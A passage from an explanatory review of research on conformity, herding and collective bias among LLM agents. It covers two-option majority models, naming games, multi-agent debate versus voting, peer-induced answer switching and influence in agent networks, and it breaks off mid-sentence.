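Choosing only four songs out of 48 also makes popularity more useful as a shortcut. When agents could read the lyrics of twelve songs, divergence under strong influence fell for every model, and the average fell from 1.19 to 0.75. Unpredictability fell less, from 0.0239 to 0.0201. Similarly, *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (Epstein, Groh and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of Music Lab with human participants and only ten songs, in which the counts had no detectable effect. The paper attributes this to participants having time to try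 every song. Letting agents assess more options before they choose may therefore weaken a cascade, but twelve out of 48 was not enough to stop one.

### Limits of the comparison

The comparison with people is loose. People listened to music and could stop after one song, while agents read lyrics and had to assess four. The median Music Lab visitor downloaded nothing, and downloading a song for oneself is a different decision from recommending it to others. Under weak influence, people saw the songs in a grid, while agents saw them in a list. Hashemi and colleagues therefore treat the human results as a rough benchmark and call for an experiment in which people do the same task as the agents. Comparisons between models don't have this problem, since every model did the same task with the same songs.

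The task also had no right answer, so the experiment can't show how often herding would turn a correct group decision into a wrong one. The prompt asked agents whether they would recommend a song to others, and a high count is some evidence that others will like it. An agent that considered the count was therefore not obviously making a mistake, but it would be if it treated copied choices as separate opinions.

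The experiment also cannot show that sharing a model caused the herding, because every population ran on a single model, with no mixed population for comparison. Herding doesn't require a shared model, since the people in Music Lab herded too. A shared model could still make herding worse. In van de Rijt's account, human cascades correct themselves because enough people resist the crowd, and a population of agents with the same weights may contain few that do. But a mixed population might herd just as much if each of its models favors songs that already have many recommendations. To test whether sharing a model matters, researchers would have to use the same songs and counts with populations that differ only in their mix of models.

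## Experiments: large populations choosing between two options

When an agent chooses among 48 songs, its own preferences and the displayed counts both affect what it recommends, and either effect is hard to measure precisely. Several research groups have therefore used a simpler task in which every agent picks one of two options. A single curve can then describe how strongly an agent follows the majority, and researchers can predict how a large group will behave using mathematics that physicists developed for magnets.

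### Two meaningless labels

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, tested ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. (*Science Advances* published a later version in 2026.) All the agents in a group ran on the same model. Half started with the label "k" and half with "z". Software picked one agent at random and showed it a list of all the others, with a random name such as "X7v" and the current label for each. In the prompt, the researchers called the others the agent's friends and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agent's reply became its new label, and the software picked another agent.

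The agents had no memory of earlier turns, couldn't see their own current label, and got no reward for agreeing. The options needed meaningless labels because the models strongly favor words such as "yes". Even "k" and "z" are not quite neutral, so the software kept swapping them at random to cancel any weak preference.

Let m be the first option's lead, meaning its supporters minus the other option's supporters, divided by the size of the group. It runs from −1 to 1, and is 0 when the group is evenly split. The probability that an agent chooses the first option is close to

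P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1, and β is the majority force. At β = 0 the agent ignores the list and in effect tosses a coin. If 60 of 100 agents support the first option, so that m = 0.2, an agent chooses it 60% of the time at β = 1, 69% at β = 2 and 88% at β = 5.

The curve fitted every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, which went slightly against small majorities. The curve was less stable for some models than others. For Llama 3 70B, two of five prompt wordings produced a very different curve.

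### The size at which agreement fails

When β = 1, agents roughly reproduce a small lead. When β is below 1, the lead shrinks and the group stays near an even split. When β is above 1, the lead grows until most agents support one label.

Even when nearly everyone supports one label, each agent still picks the other with a probability of about e^(−2β). At β = 2, this leaves about one dissenter in a group of 50 and about 18 in a group of 1,000. A group can quickly reach full agreement only if the expected number of dissenters is around one or less. For N agents, this requires a β of at least ½ ln N, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. De Marzo and colleagues derive the same threshold from the size of the random fluctuations around the majority.

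For most of the models, the majority force β also fell as the list got longer, even though larger groups needed a stronger one. β fell to the threshold at a critical size of about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. Beyond the critical size, the time needed for full agreement grows exponentially with the number of agents.

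These limits apply to unanimity, a strict standard. A group of 1,000 agents with β = 2 would fail to meet it even though 98% of them supported the same label, and a vote among them would be just as lopsided as in a group that met it. Herding disappears only when β falls below 1, as it did for some models in larger groups.

Inability to count does not fully explain why some models followed the majority only weakly. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku could not follow the majority even in groups of 20, but they did well when asked which letter was more frequent in a sequence. On sequences of 501 letters with a nearly even split, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-4 Turbo. The models differed in how they responded to a list of other agents' choices.

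The critical size rose steeply with a model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. De Marzo and colleagues compare it with Dunbar's number, the roughly 150 relationships a person can supposedly maintain. The comparison is weak, since picking the more common of two letters requires no relationships. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* makes a similar objection and quotes De Marzo as saying that the agents have shown only a basic ingredient of working together.

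### When the model prefers one option

Real options are rarely interchangeable. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the experiment with nine newer models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. Most were political, such as "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", and a few were as harmless as "pizza" and "pasta". The groups had 50 agents, and the law needed one more number:

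P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

Here h is the model's bias toward the first option, expressed as the lead the other option needs to cancel it. An agent is indifferent when the other option leads by 55 to 45 if h = 0.1, or by 70 to 30 if h = 0.4.

As with human cascades, an early majority for the option the model disfavours lasts only if agents choose it at least as often as they see others choose it. The table gives the formula's results for β = 2.

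| Agents shown supporting the disfavoured option | Chance of choosing it, h = 0.1 | Chance of choosing it, h = 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | 50% | 23% |
| 60% | 60% | 31% |
| 70% | 77% | 50% |
| 80% | 88% | 69% |
| 90% | 94% | 83% |
| 100% | 97% | 92% |

With h = 0.1, a 70% majority for the option the model disfavours grows until it settles at about 96% of agents. With h = 0.4, any majority for that option, even a unanimous one, shrinks until the group has switched to the option the model prefers.

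The boundary between these cases follows from the condition for a group to be at rest, m = tanh(β(m + h)). The group can get stuck if this equation has a stable solution on the disfavoured side, which requires β to be above 1 and the size of h to be below

h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2, this is 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27. A bias of 0.1 is below the limit and one of 0.4 is above it. In a finite group, a long run of chance choices could eventually free a stuck population, but the wait may be extremely long.

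De Marzo and colleagues tested the boundary by starting populations with 95% of agents on the disfavoured option, using 20 random pairs for each model. The formula correctly distinguished the pairs where the population stayed on that option from those where it moved back to the favoured one. With Gemma 3 27B, for example, populations that started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" consistently moved to the first. When 90% of agents started on the second, almost all runs stayed there. Populations of the same model always settled on "renewable energy", whatever the starting split.

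By this criterion, populations could get stuck on more than 60% of the pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% with GPT-5 mini. Getting stuck still requires an early majority against the model's bias, and a group that starts evenly split will usually settle on the option the model favors. The wording of the prompt can also change whether a pair meets the criterion.

De Marzo and colleagues call a stuck population "collectively misaligned". "Misaligned" usually describes AI that departs from human values or intentions, but here it means only that a group has settled on something other than what it would choose if it started evenly split. A population stuck on pasta would count as misaligned, and so would one that conformity had pushed away from the model's own preference toward an option most people prefer.

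### Temporary influence with lasting effects

Agents that always support the same option can create an early majority. De Marzo and colleagues added such stubborn agents to a population and later removed them. If β and h put the pair of opinions in the region where populations can get stuck, enough stubborn agents could push the group past a tipping point, and it stayed on the new option after they left. Outside that region, the group returned to its original choice, even after much heavier pressure.

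Physicists call this hysteresis, as when a magnet stays magnetised after the outside field is gone. The effect of the stubborn agents persists even though no agent remembers them, because each agent reads the list of current choices, and the stubborn agents helped create the majority in that list. Removing a bad influence may therefore fail to undo its results. The number of stubborn agents needed varied greatly between pairs, and the theory predicted it fairly well from β and h.

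Switching to another model might not help much if its biases are similar. Across the 100 pairs, most models' biases were positively correlated, more strongly within a family than between developers. This resembles the shared errors of models that answer separately. A population of mixed models might still lean in one direction, but De Marzo and colleagues did not test such a population.

### Agreement with little copying

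A population can also become nearly unanimous with hardly any copying. In *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, De Nobili (2026) placed agents on a square grid. Each agent saw only the states of its four neighbours and answered "yes" or "no" when asked which state it would like. The agents ran on one of three small open-weight models. At low temperatures they mostly agreed, which could be mistaken for conformity.

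De Nobili used the record of every update to separate the neighbours' influence from the model's bias toward one of the words. The bias outweighed the neighbours' influence in all three models. The fitted values for Llama 3.1 8B at the lowest temperature imply that an agent would say "yes" about 94% of the time even if all four of its neighbours said "no". For Phi-4-mini, the neighbours had almost no influence. De Nobili somewhat overstates the difference for Llama by comparing the bias with the influence of a single neighbour. The combined influence of four neighbours was about half as strong as the bias.

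Because of the strong bias toward "yes", the result is weak evidence of how much these models would copy if the labels were neutral. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia avoided that bias by using the labels "k" and "z". The result does show why researchers need to fit β and h separately before calling agreement herding.

### Learning a word from one partner at a time

Agents in larger systems may never see all the other agents' choices. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, studied this situation with the naming game, which researchers had earlier used with people. Two randomly paired agents each choose a name from a list without seeing the other's choice. Each gains 100 points if the names match and loses 50 if they don't. Each agent sees a record of its last five encounters in its prompt but isn't told that it belongs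 to a population.

With 24 agents and ten letters to choose from, every population eventually settled on one letter. For three of the four models, this took about 15 rounds of 24 encounters each. Nobody had asked the population as a whole to agree, but agents earned points for matching a partner and nearly always repeated a letter that had matched, so successful letters spread.

Some letters won much more often than others, even when agents had shown no clear preference in their first choice. Ashery and colleagues traced how this happened in a version with only two letters, Q and M. Llama 3.1 70B agents picked M 50.8% of the time in their first encounter and 48.7% in their second, both indistinguishable from an even split, but 56.3% in their third.

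The difference came from how the model responded to particular histories. An agent that had played M and seen Q, and then played Q and seen M, chose M next 85% of the time. An agent with the same history but with the letters swapped chose Q only 45% of the time. M therefore had an advantage that appeared only after a few encounters, and every later success with M strengthened that advantage.

Agents with the same weights share a way of responding to experience, and this can favour one option even if their first choices are balanced. Any independent baseline that records only what agents choose before they interact will miss this bias.

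Ashery and colleagues also introduced agents that always played the losing letter. The share of such agents needed to overturn an established convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. One Llama 3.1 population that started out agreeing on the weaker letter abandoned it without any outside pressure.

### How group size changes the winner

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) extended the game to much larger populations and to pairs of socially loaded words. With two words and a memory of five encounters, an agent can have only 1,365 different histories. The researchers recorded each model's probability of choosing either word after each history, then simulated agents by sampling from those probabilities instead of running the model at each step. The results closely matched those from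 populations of agents that ran the actual models. The largest simulated population had a million agents, according to Quadir's account for City St George's, University of London.

Across four models and eleven pairs of words, interaction changed the agents' initial preferences in different ways:

- It amplified some. Llama 3.1 agents that already leaned toward "Mexican" over "American" settled on "Mexican" more often than their first choices would suggest.
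- It created others from nothing. GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but their populations favoured "African".
- It reversed a few. Llama agents individually preferred "straight" to "gay", yet populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

The agents used the words only as names in a matching game, so these outcomes are not opinions about the groups the words describe. The outcomes also depended on the model. Agents on all four models started with nearly the same preferences between "her" and "his", but Qwen and Phi populations settled on "her", while GPT and Llama populations settled on "his".

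Larger populations were more predictable. GPT-4o populations settled on "African" in 59.9% of runs with three agents, 72.0% with ten, 98.1% with 100 and essentially all runs with 1,000. The population size at which the winner became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000. However, large Llama populations often failed to settle on either word when the choice was between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more".

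A test with a handful of agents can miss a bias that decides the outcome in a large deployment. Flint and colleagues explicitly use "misalignment" to mean a mismatch between individual preferences and the group's choice, not a departure from human values.

### Agreement by luck

Small groups are less predictable because chance has more influence. In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, Tanaka (2026) built a simple model of this effect. Each agent has a probability of using each word. A randomly chosen speaker says one word, drawn from its probabilities, and the listener moves its own probabilities a fraction α of the way toward always using that word.

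If speakers could pass on their full probabilities, a population of undecided agents would stay undecided. But a speaker split evenly between "Cat" and "Dog" has to say one of them, and a listener that hears "Cat" becomes a little more likely to say "Cat" to someone else. Repeated many times, this is enough to bring the whole population to agree on a word that no agent initially preferred, much as early draws determine the final mix in a Pólya urn.

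A slight bias changes the odds. If b is a small bias toward "Cat" each time an agent speaks, then in a group of N agents that starts undecided,

P("Cat" wins) ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(−Nb/α))

Suppose α is 0.2 and b is 0.01, so that an undecided agent says "Cat" 50.25% of the time. "Cat" then wins about 60% of the time among eight agents and more than 99% of the time among 100. The bias starts to outweigh luck at around α/b agents, which is 20 in this example. This number is larger when listeners adapt more strongly to each word.

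Tanaka found the same pattern with GPT-4o agents choosing between "Dog" and "Cat". The winner varied between runs with eight agents, but "Cat" won consistently with 800. In separate tests, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 agents chose between meaningless labels. The number of encounters needed for agreement grew roughly with the square of the group's size, as the theory predicts, but these groups had at most 32 agents and Tanaka ran each size only five times.

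Tanaka concludes that agreement alone is not evidence that a group reasoned its way to an answer. It may reflect luck in a small group, or a bias too slight to notice in a single agent in a large one. However, the simple model can't produce the reversals that Flint and colleagues found, because a fixed bias only helps the word it favours, and reversals require agents whose preferences change with their history.

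### Do larger groups agree less or more?

Larger groups were less likely to agree in the experiment with "k" and "z" but more predictable in the naming game. Flint and colleagues attribute the difference to what the agents see, which is probably a large part of the explanation. With "k" and "z", each agent reads every other agent's choice, or 999 entries in a group of 1,000, and most of the older models followed the majority less closely as the list grew. In the naming game, an agent reads five encounters whether the population has ten members or 10,000, so adding agents averages out the luck of individual encounters without changing how each agent behaves.

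The studies also measured different things. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia asked whether every agent ended up with the same label, and they swapped the labels to remove any preference between them, which left no reason for one label to win consistently. Flint and colleagues asked which word won, and counted a population as having agreed once 98% of recent encounters were matches. A population could meet that threshold even if about 1% of its agents never used the winning word, so the winner in a large population can be completely predictable even when agreement is not unanimous.

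The weakening of the majority force in larger groups may be specific to older models. When De Marzo and colleagues varied the group from 20 to 500 agents in their 2026 study, β stayed about the same or rose slightly, while the bias h tended to shrink. They tested only three models and three pairs of opinions, but if the pattern holds more widely, larger groups that see everyone's choices will get stuck on disfavoured options more easily. None of these studies made a direct comparison, which would give the same model the same two words and vary only whether agents see the full list or a few recent partners.

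### Do more capable models follow the majority more or less?

When agents chose between "k" and "z", those built on models with higher MMLU scores stayed in agreement in larger groups because they followed majorities more closely. In the song experiment by Hashemi and colleagues, populations of agents built on more capable models stayed closer to their independent choices.

One explanation is that agents could judge the songs using the lyrics and their persona's favourite genres. When the options are meaningless letters, the list of other agents' choices is the only information in the prompt, and a model that is better at using its prompt will probably make more use of that list. A more capable model might have a higher β in the formula and still herd less on songs, if reading the lyrics gives it stronger preferences.

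The 2026 opinion experiment offers only partial support. Even though its options had meaning, larger models tended to follow the majority more than smaller ones from the same family, but the difference was pronounced only for Qwen2.5. The larger models' biases were slightly stronger than the smaller models' in the Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families and much weaker in Qwen2.5. The experiment was still a poor test of judgment, because the prompt gave the agents only the names of the two opinions, without arguments or evidence.

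Reasoning is another possible explanation, since working through a choice before answering may weaken the pull of the majority, whatever the options are. In the song experiment, the most capable models were mostly reasoning models, and these accounted for much of the trend. The models in the "k" and "z" experiment were from before reasoning models were widespread, and De Marzo and colleagues ran their 2026 models with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum where possible. The experiments also differed in the number of options and in the display, which showed a running count for each song but a list of individual agents for each pair of opinions.

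De Marzo and colleagues think stuck populations are likely to become more common as models improve. Hashemi and colleagues instead expect herding on simple tasks to decline, but warn that harder tasks, direct communication and rewards for conforming could increase it. Neither trend can safely be used for prediction yet, because capability, reasoning and the information available to agents all changed together between the experiments. Researchers could separate these factors by running the same models with reasoning on and off, first on bare labels and then on options with evidence attached, ideally including some questions with a right answer.

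## Experiments: small groups that see each other's answers before deciding

A fitted majority force measures how strongly agents follow a majority, but not whether following it is a mistake. When a question has a known answer, researchers can count how often seeing other agents' answers changes an agent's answer from wrong to right, and how often from right to wrong. Most of these experiments use groups of two to ten agents built on the same base model.

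### How a debate works

In multi-agent debate, several agents first answer the same question separately. In each later round, every agent gets the question again, along with its own last answer and those of the other agents, usually with their reasoning. The agents all revise their answers at the same time. After a fixed number of rounds, software selects the most common answer. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) describes some designs that instead let a judge decide or continue until all the agents agree.

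Debate became popular because it seemed to work. In 2023, Du and colleagues reported that it raised accuracy on factual and mathematical questions, and Tillmann cites several other studies in which groups of agents outperformed single agents. But a group can also outperform a single agent without debate, by voting on its members' first answers.

### Debate compared with a plain vote

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, measured the effects of voting and debate separately. They had five agents answer questions from seven benchmarks and compared a vote on their first answers with a vote after debate. The table shows average accuracy when every agent saw all the others' answers.

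| Model | One agent | Vote, no debate | Two rounds of debate | Five rounds of debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

Choi and colleagues conclude that voting accounts for most of the gain usually credited to debate. With Qwen, the vote's higher average comes entirely from two mathematics benchmarks. On one of them, a set of 100 arithmetic problems, the plain vote scored 99% and two rounds of debate scored 76%. On the other five benchmarks, two rounds of debate matched the vote or beat it by up to 2.7 percentage points. With Llama, the vote scored higher on five of the seven. In a smaller test with three GPT-4 agents, voting and one round of debate always scored within a percentage point of each other.

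Some of the early gains from debate may have come from how researchers extracted the answers. Software has to find the final answer in each agent's text, and it can miss a correct one. On a set of school mathematics problems, Choi and colleagues scored Qwen with the method Du and colleagues had used, and debate scored 75% to voting's 67%. When they told agents to write the final answer in a fixed format, voting scored 94% and debate 89%. They tested this with one model on one benchmark, so the result can't show that all the early gains were artefacts.

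### The martingale result

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation for why debate adds so little. In their model, an agent's belief is a tally of points for each possible answer. An agent with 7 points for the right answer and 3 for a wrong one gives the right answer 70% of the time. In each round, it adds one point for every answer it sees, including its own.

If five agents all start with this tally, 3.5 of them give the right answer on average. The average tally after one round is therefore 10.5 points out of 15 for the right answer, which is still 70%. In any particular debate, the share will change, rising to 80% if all five agents are right, for example, or falling to 60% if only two are. The share is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value is always its current value. The share of red balls in a Pólya urn is another example.

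In this example, debate makes the final vote slightly worse. The majority of the five agents is right 83.7% of the time before the debate and 82.6% after one round. Their average belief hasn't changed, but all five have now seen the same answers, so they are more likely to be wrong together.

The theorem requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it sees. This holds if all the agents start with the same belief and see everyone's answers. It can fail if, for example, four agents are arranged in a ring and see only their neighbours.

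More questionably, the theorem assumes that every answer counts for one point, however good the reasoning behind it. If agents could tell good arguments from bad ones, right answers would carry more weight and belief in them would rise on average. Choi and colleagues tested an extreme version of this by using the answer key to stop agents from revising once they were right. On formal logic questions, this raised Qwen's accuracy after five rounds from 50% to 68%. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that debate helps, because it covers the case where agents are no better at recognising a right answer than at producing one.

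As evidence for the theorem, Choi and colleagues show that agents' average accuracy stays roughly flat from round to round. Qwen agents in debate averaged 66.9% across the seven benchmarks in the first round and 64.4% in the fifth. Single Qwen agents averaged 72.1%, so the largest drop seems to have come when agents first saw each other's answers, before the flat stretch began. For this model, debate did somewhat worse than the theorem predicts.

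### How often agents change their minds alone

An agent that changes its answer during a debate may not be responding to the other agents. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, tested this with five GPT-4o agents on 4,900 difficult multiple-choice questions. Even at temperature zero, the agents disagreed on 1,048 of the questions. Each agent then reconsidered nearly all of the disputed questions under three separate conditions.

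When agents saw only their own earlier answer, they changed it 37% of the time. They changed it 47% of the time when they also saw the other agents' answers, and 51% when they saw the others' reasoning as well. Without the first condition, a researcher might have counted every change as herding.

Individual agents answered 45.9% of the disputed questions correctly after the full exchange of reasoning, compared with 42.2% after reconsidering alone. But across all 4,900 questions, the majority vote was right 77.35% of the time in both conditions, up from 76.22% before any revision. The exchange produced a correct vote on 107 questions that the vote got wrong when agents reconsidered alone, and a wrong vote on another 107 that it had gotten right. An agent that switches to the majority answer can improve its own score without changing the vote.

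### Three ways a debate can fail

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had ten agents built on the same small model debate difficult mathematics problems and university-level multiple-choice questions. Another ten agents revised their own answers the same number of times without seeing anyone else's, and then voted. The table compares the two groups after three rounds. "Agreement" is the average share of agents that gave the most common answer.

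| Model and test | Accuracy, debate | Accuracy, revising alone | Agreement, debate | Agreement, revising alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 58.8% | 61.0% | 83.5% | 73.0% |
| Ministral 3 8B, mathematics | 20.7% | 48.3% | 42.3% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 39.3% | 41.0% | 67.6% | 46.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 60.7% | 66.7% | 90.1% | 81.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B, multiple choice | 62.0% | 65.3% | 83.5% | 84.1% |
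| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 45.0% | 47.7% | 79.6% | 64.0% |

Revising alone was more accurate than debate in every row, though the differences for Llama could be due to chance. Debate also used two to three times as many tokens. Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute its poor results to three failures.

On the multiple-choice questions, Qwen agents gave the previous round's most common answer 85.5% of the time. This figure greatly overstates how much they copied the majority, because agents that never saw each other's answers already agreed 81.7% of the time. The rise in agreement from 81.7% to 90.1% is a better measure of the effect of seeing other agents' answers. Agreement among Llama agents rose by 16 to 21 percentage points, with no gain in accuracy.

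Other agents abandoned right answers without moving toward the majority. On the mathematics problems, Ministral agents abandoned a right answer 70% of the time after reading the others' reasoning, and they agreed with each other less. Bertalanič and Fortuna also gave agents reasoning about unrelated problems, which lowered Ministral's accuracy from 48.3% to 31.3%. Much of the damage therefore seems to come from reading extra text, whatever its content. The limit of 350 tokens per answer may also have contributed, since in pilot runs on the multiple-choice test it kept many of Ministral's answers from following the required format.

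In the last failure, the group votes down a right answer that at least one agent gave. In multiple-choice debates among Llama agents, at least one agent had the right answer on 69.3% of questions, but the group chose it on only 45.0%. Bertalanič and Fortuna treat this gap as discarded knowledge, though some of it is probably lucky guessing. If ten agents each picked one of four options at random, at least one would be right 94% of the time, and no voting rule could pick out the right answer better than chance.

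These results come from small models with no assigned roles, and larger models may debate better. The GPT-4o agents in Hao and colleagues' study at least did no worse in a group than alone.

### What makes an agent switch

In *Herd Behavior*, Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025) examined how individual GPT-4o mini agents switch answers. They first recorded the probability that an agent gave each option in a multiple-choice question, then told it that a peer had chosen a particular option and asked again.

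Agents switched most often when they had given their own answer a low probability and the peer's answer a high one. Across six benchmarks, agents changed their answer 48% of the time when the peer named the agent's second choice, and 29% of the time when it named the option the agent thought least likely. Cho and colleagues call the probability an agent gave the peer's answer "perceived confidence", but it measures how plausible the agent already found that answer, since the peer expressed no confidence.

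Switching in this way is largely rational. An agent that gives A a 45% chance and B a 40% chance needs only weak evidence to prefer B. Following a peer also makes sense if the peer is better informed, for example because it has read a document the agent hasn't. Most debate experiments leave out this case, since all the agents read the same question and run on the same model, so they may underestimate how useful an exchange is among agents with different information.

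Descriptions of the peer had modest effects. Agents switched 51% of the time when the peer was described as having a graduate degree and 46% when it was described as having a high school diploma. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) found no detectable difference between answers labelled as coming from a teammate, from a tool or from no stated source. In 49 of the 51 cases where agents gave up a right answer, they adopted the wrong answer they had been shown.

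How Cho and colleagues presented several peers' answers mattered more. When they gave totals, such as "3 agents think the answer is A", agents mostly kept their answer if more peers agreed than disagreed. When the researchers listed each peer's answer and reasons separately, agents switched more often on factual questions, and the number of peers on each side had little influence. Listing the disagreeing peers first also increased switching, even though the information was the same.

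Groups can make better decisions when agents switch answers more often. In a test with five agents, Cho and colleagues combined three features that encourage switching: peers' answers came with reasons, disagreeing peers appeared first, and peers were described as having graduate degrees. They compared this with a presentation designed to discourage switching, which gave no reasons. On difficult factual questions, the agents changed their answers 63% of the time instead of 36%, and the group was unanimous and right on 29% of questions instead of 16%. It was also unanimous less often, so a unanimous answer was right about 54% of the time instead of 23%. The reasons probably account for most of the improvement, but the test can't separate their effect from that of the other two features.

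### How one round can overturn a correct majority

Suppose a shop cuts the price of an $80 kettle by 25% and then raises the new price by 25%. Five agents built on the same model work out the final price. Three correctly calculate $75. The other two assume that the changes cancel out and answer $80. A vote at this point would choose $75.

Each agent also states its confidence. The three that calculated are cautious and say 60%, 60% and 65%. The other two both say 95% because the shortcut feels obvious. In the next round, every agent sees all five answers and chooses whichever answer has the higher total confidence.

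| Answer | Agents in round 1 | Total stated confidence | Agents in round 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $75 (right) | 3 | 185 | 0 |
| $80 (wrong) | 2 | 190 | 5 |

One round of copying has turned a 3-to-2 majority for the correct answer into a unanimous wrong answer. More rounds won't help, because no agent now sees anyone defending $75. If the agents had followed the majority instead, all five would have settled on $75, which is no better than taking a vote at the start.

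Giving weight to confidence is not justified here, because the stated figures are inaccurate and the agents' errors are not independent. Both wrong agents took the same shortcut, so the second adds no real evidence, and their confidence reflects how obvious the shortcut seemed. Confidence can play a similar role in real debates. Bertalanič and Fortuna listed peers in order of stated confidence, found extreme overconfidence in every configuration, and observed that agents were especially likely to follow the peer at the top of the list.

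### Are agents easier to mislead than to correct?

In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) had four small open-weight models answer 2,500 multiple-choice questions, then showed each model six invented peer answers without reasons. In the baseline, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each chose a different wrong one. In other versions, all six gave the right answer or all six gave the same wrong one.

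When all peers gave the same wrong answer, models abandoned 62.9% of their right answers, up from 15.6% at baseline. When all peers gave the right answer, models corrected only 51.5% of their wrong answers, up from 32.7% at baseline. Wrong peers also made existing errors more alike, as 56.8% of initially wrong answers changed to the peers' wrong answer.

The design explains part of this asymmetry. The right answer already had the most support in the baseline, so going from three right peers to six was a smaller change than going from scattered wrong answers to six identical ones. Questions a model first got wrong are also likely to be harder, as Qu and colleagues acknowledge. The averages also combine very different models. Qwen2.5-7B followed unanimous peers almost every time, whether they were wrong (95.5%) or right (98.2%), while Gemma 2 9B rarely followed them in either case.

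*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) includes a baseline with no peers. On a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the agent endorsed a false answer 14.2% of the time on its own, 9.0% after seeing only correct peers and 32.6% after seeing only wrong ones. Wrong peers changed the overall rate by far more, but the agent had few errors to correct. As a share of the answers that could change in each direction, correct peers had the larger effect. On net, they removed more than a third of the agent's errors, while wrong peers spoiled about a fifth of its good answers.

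When peers are real agents instead of invented ones, seeing their answers can correct wrong agents more often than it misleads right ones. Among agents that had kept their answer when reconsidering alone, Hao and colleagues compared those that started out right with those that started out wrong but had at least one right peer. After adjusting for how many peers supported the agent's own answer, wrong agents adopted the right answer about nine percentage points more often than right agents adopted a wrong one.

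Among the wrong agents that had kept their answer when reconsidering alone, 49% had no peer with the right answer, and only 11% faced a majority that was right. Shared errors limit debate because an agent that needs correcting is often grouped with others that are also wrong.

### One agent that decides for the group

Some systems have a single representative agent read the others' answers and make the final decision. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave a representative agent five peer answers, each with a short justification. They secretly told zero to five of the peers to argue for a particular wrong answer.

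Most models withstood one or two misleading peers, but accuracy fell sharply once there were three. Gemma 3 12B was right less than 10% of the time when all five peers were misleading. The reasoning model o4-mini also did much worse once most of its peers were misleading.

The number of misleading peers mattered, but peers were also generally more persuasive when they ran on more capable models or made longer arguments. When a single misleading peer wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence, Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points on questions whose text contained clear evidence for the right answer.

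The instructions probably account for some of this deference. Ko and colleagues told the representative to choose an answer "based on the responses generated by other agents" and not to explain its choice, so an agent that follows three peers out of five is doing roughly what it was told to do. The misleading peers also all argued for the same wrong answer. Independent agents would do this less often, but agents that share a model's errors might do it without being instructed to.

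## Network experiments and platform data: which agents and posts attract attention

In the debates and naming games, software decided which agents saw each other's answers. In a larger system, agents may choose whom to consult, and an agent that many others rely on can spread its mistakes widely. In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) let agents decide how closely to work with one another and tracked which ones became prominent.

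### How the agents form links

The agents either answer questions about passages from old books or debate everyday topics, such as whether language apps can make a learner fluent. Each question comes with five snippets of text, and each agent gets only one, so it needs information from other agents. Every run has two types of agents, which differ in base model, role or both.

A run starts with two agents of each type and lasts 100 steps. At each step, a program either adds an agent and pairs it with existing ones, or pairs existing agents with each other. One agent in each pair writes a paragraph to persuade the other to work with it. The other reads it and decides how much of three resources to grant: tokens, extra rounds of conversation and reasoning effort. The program then rescales the grants so that every step adds the same total. Only about half of the steps add an agent, so a run with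 the default settings would end with about 54 agents, not the 100 that Zhang and Krishnamurthy describe.

Influence here is the communication a type sends divided by the communication it receives. A type that sends twice as much as it receives has an influence of 2.

### Stronger models and favoured roles

When the two types of agent differed only in base model, the type with the stronger model usually gained more influence. For example, GPT-4.1 outranked GPT-4.1 mini, and Llama 3.3 70B outranked Llama 3.1 8B. Every prompt named both agents' models, so agents may have trusted GPT-4.1 more because of its name rather than because it wrote better pitches.

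An agent's role also affected its influence. In groups that ran entirely on Gemini 3.5 Flash, explainers became more influential than verifiers, and proponents in a debate became more influential than opponents. Zhang and Krishnamurthy then gave the explainers and proponents a weaker model, while the verifiers and opponents kept the stronger one. The explainers and proponents still generally had more influence.

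Zhang and Krishnamurthy call this a glass-ceiling effect, after the invisible barriers that keep qualified people out of senior jobs. The term may be too strong, because a score that rewards sending information will tend to favour explainers, whose job is to send it, over verifiers, whose job is to check it.

### The advantage built into the protocol

The program does not give both types equal exposure. It first picks a type, favouring the one with more communication so far, and then picks an agent of that type at random. For receivers, the probability of picking type R is

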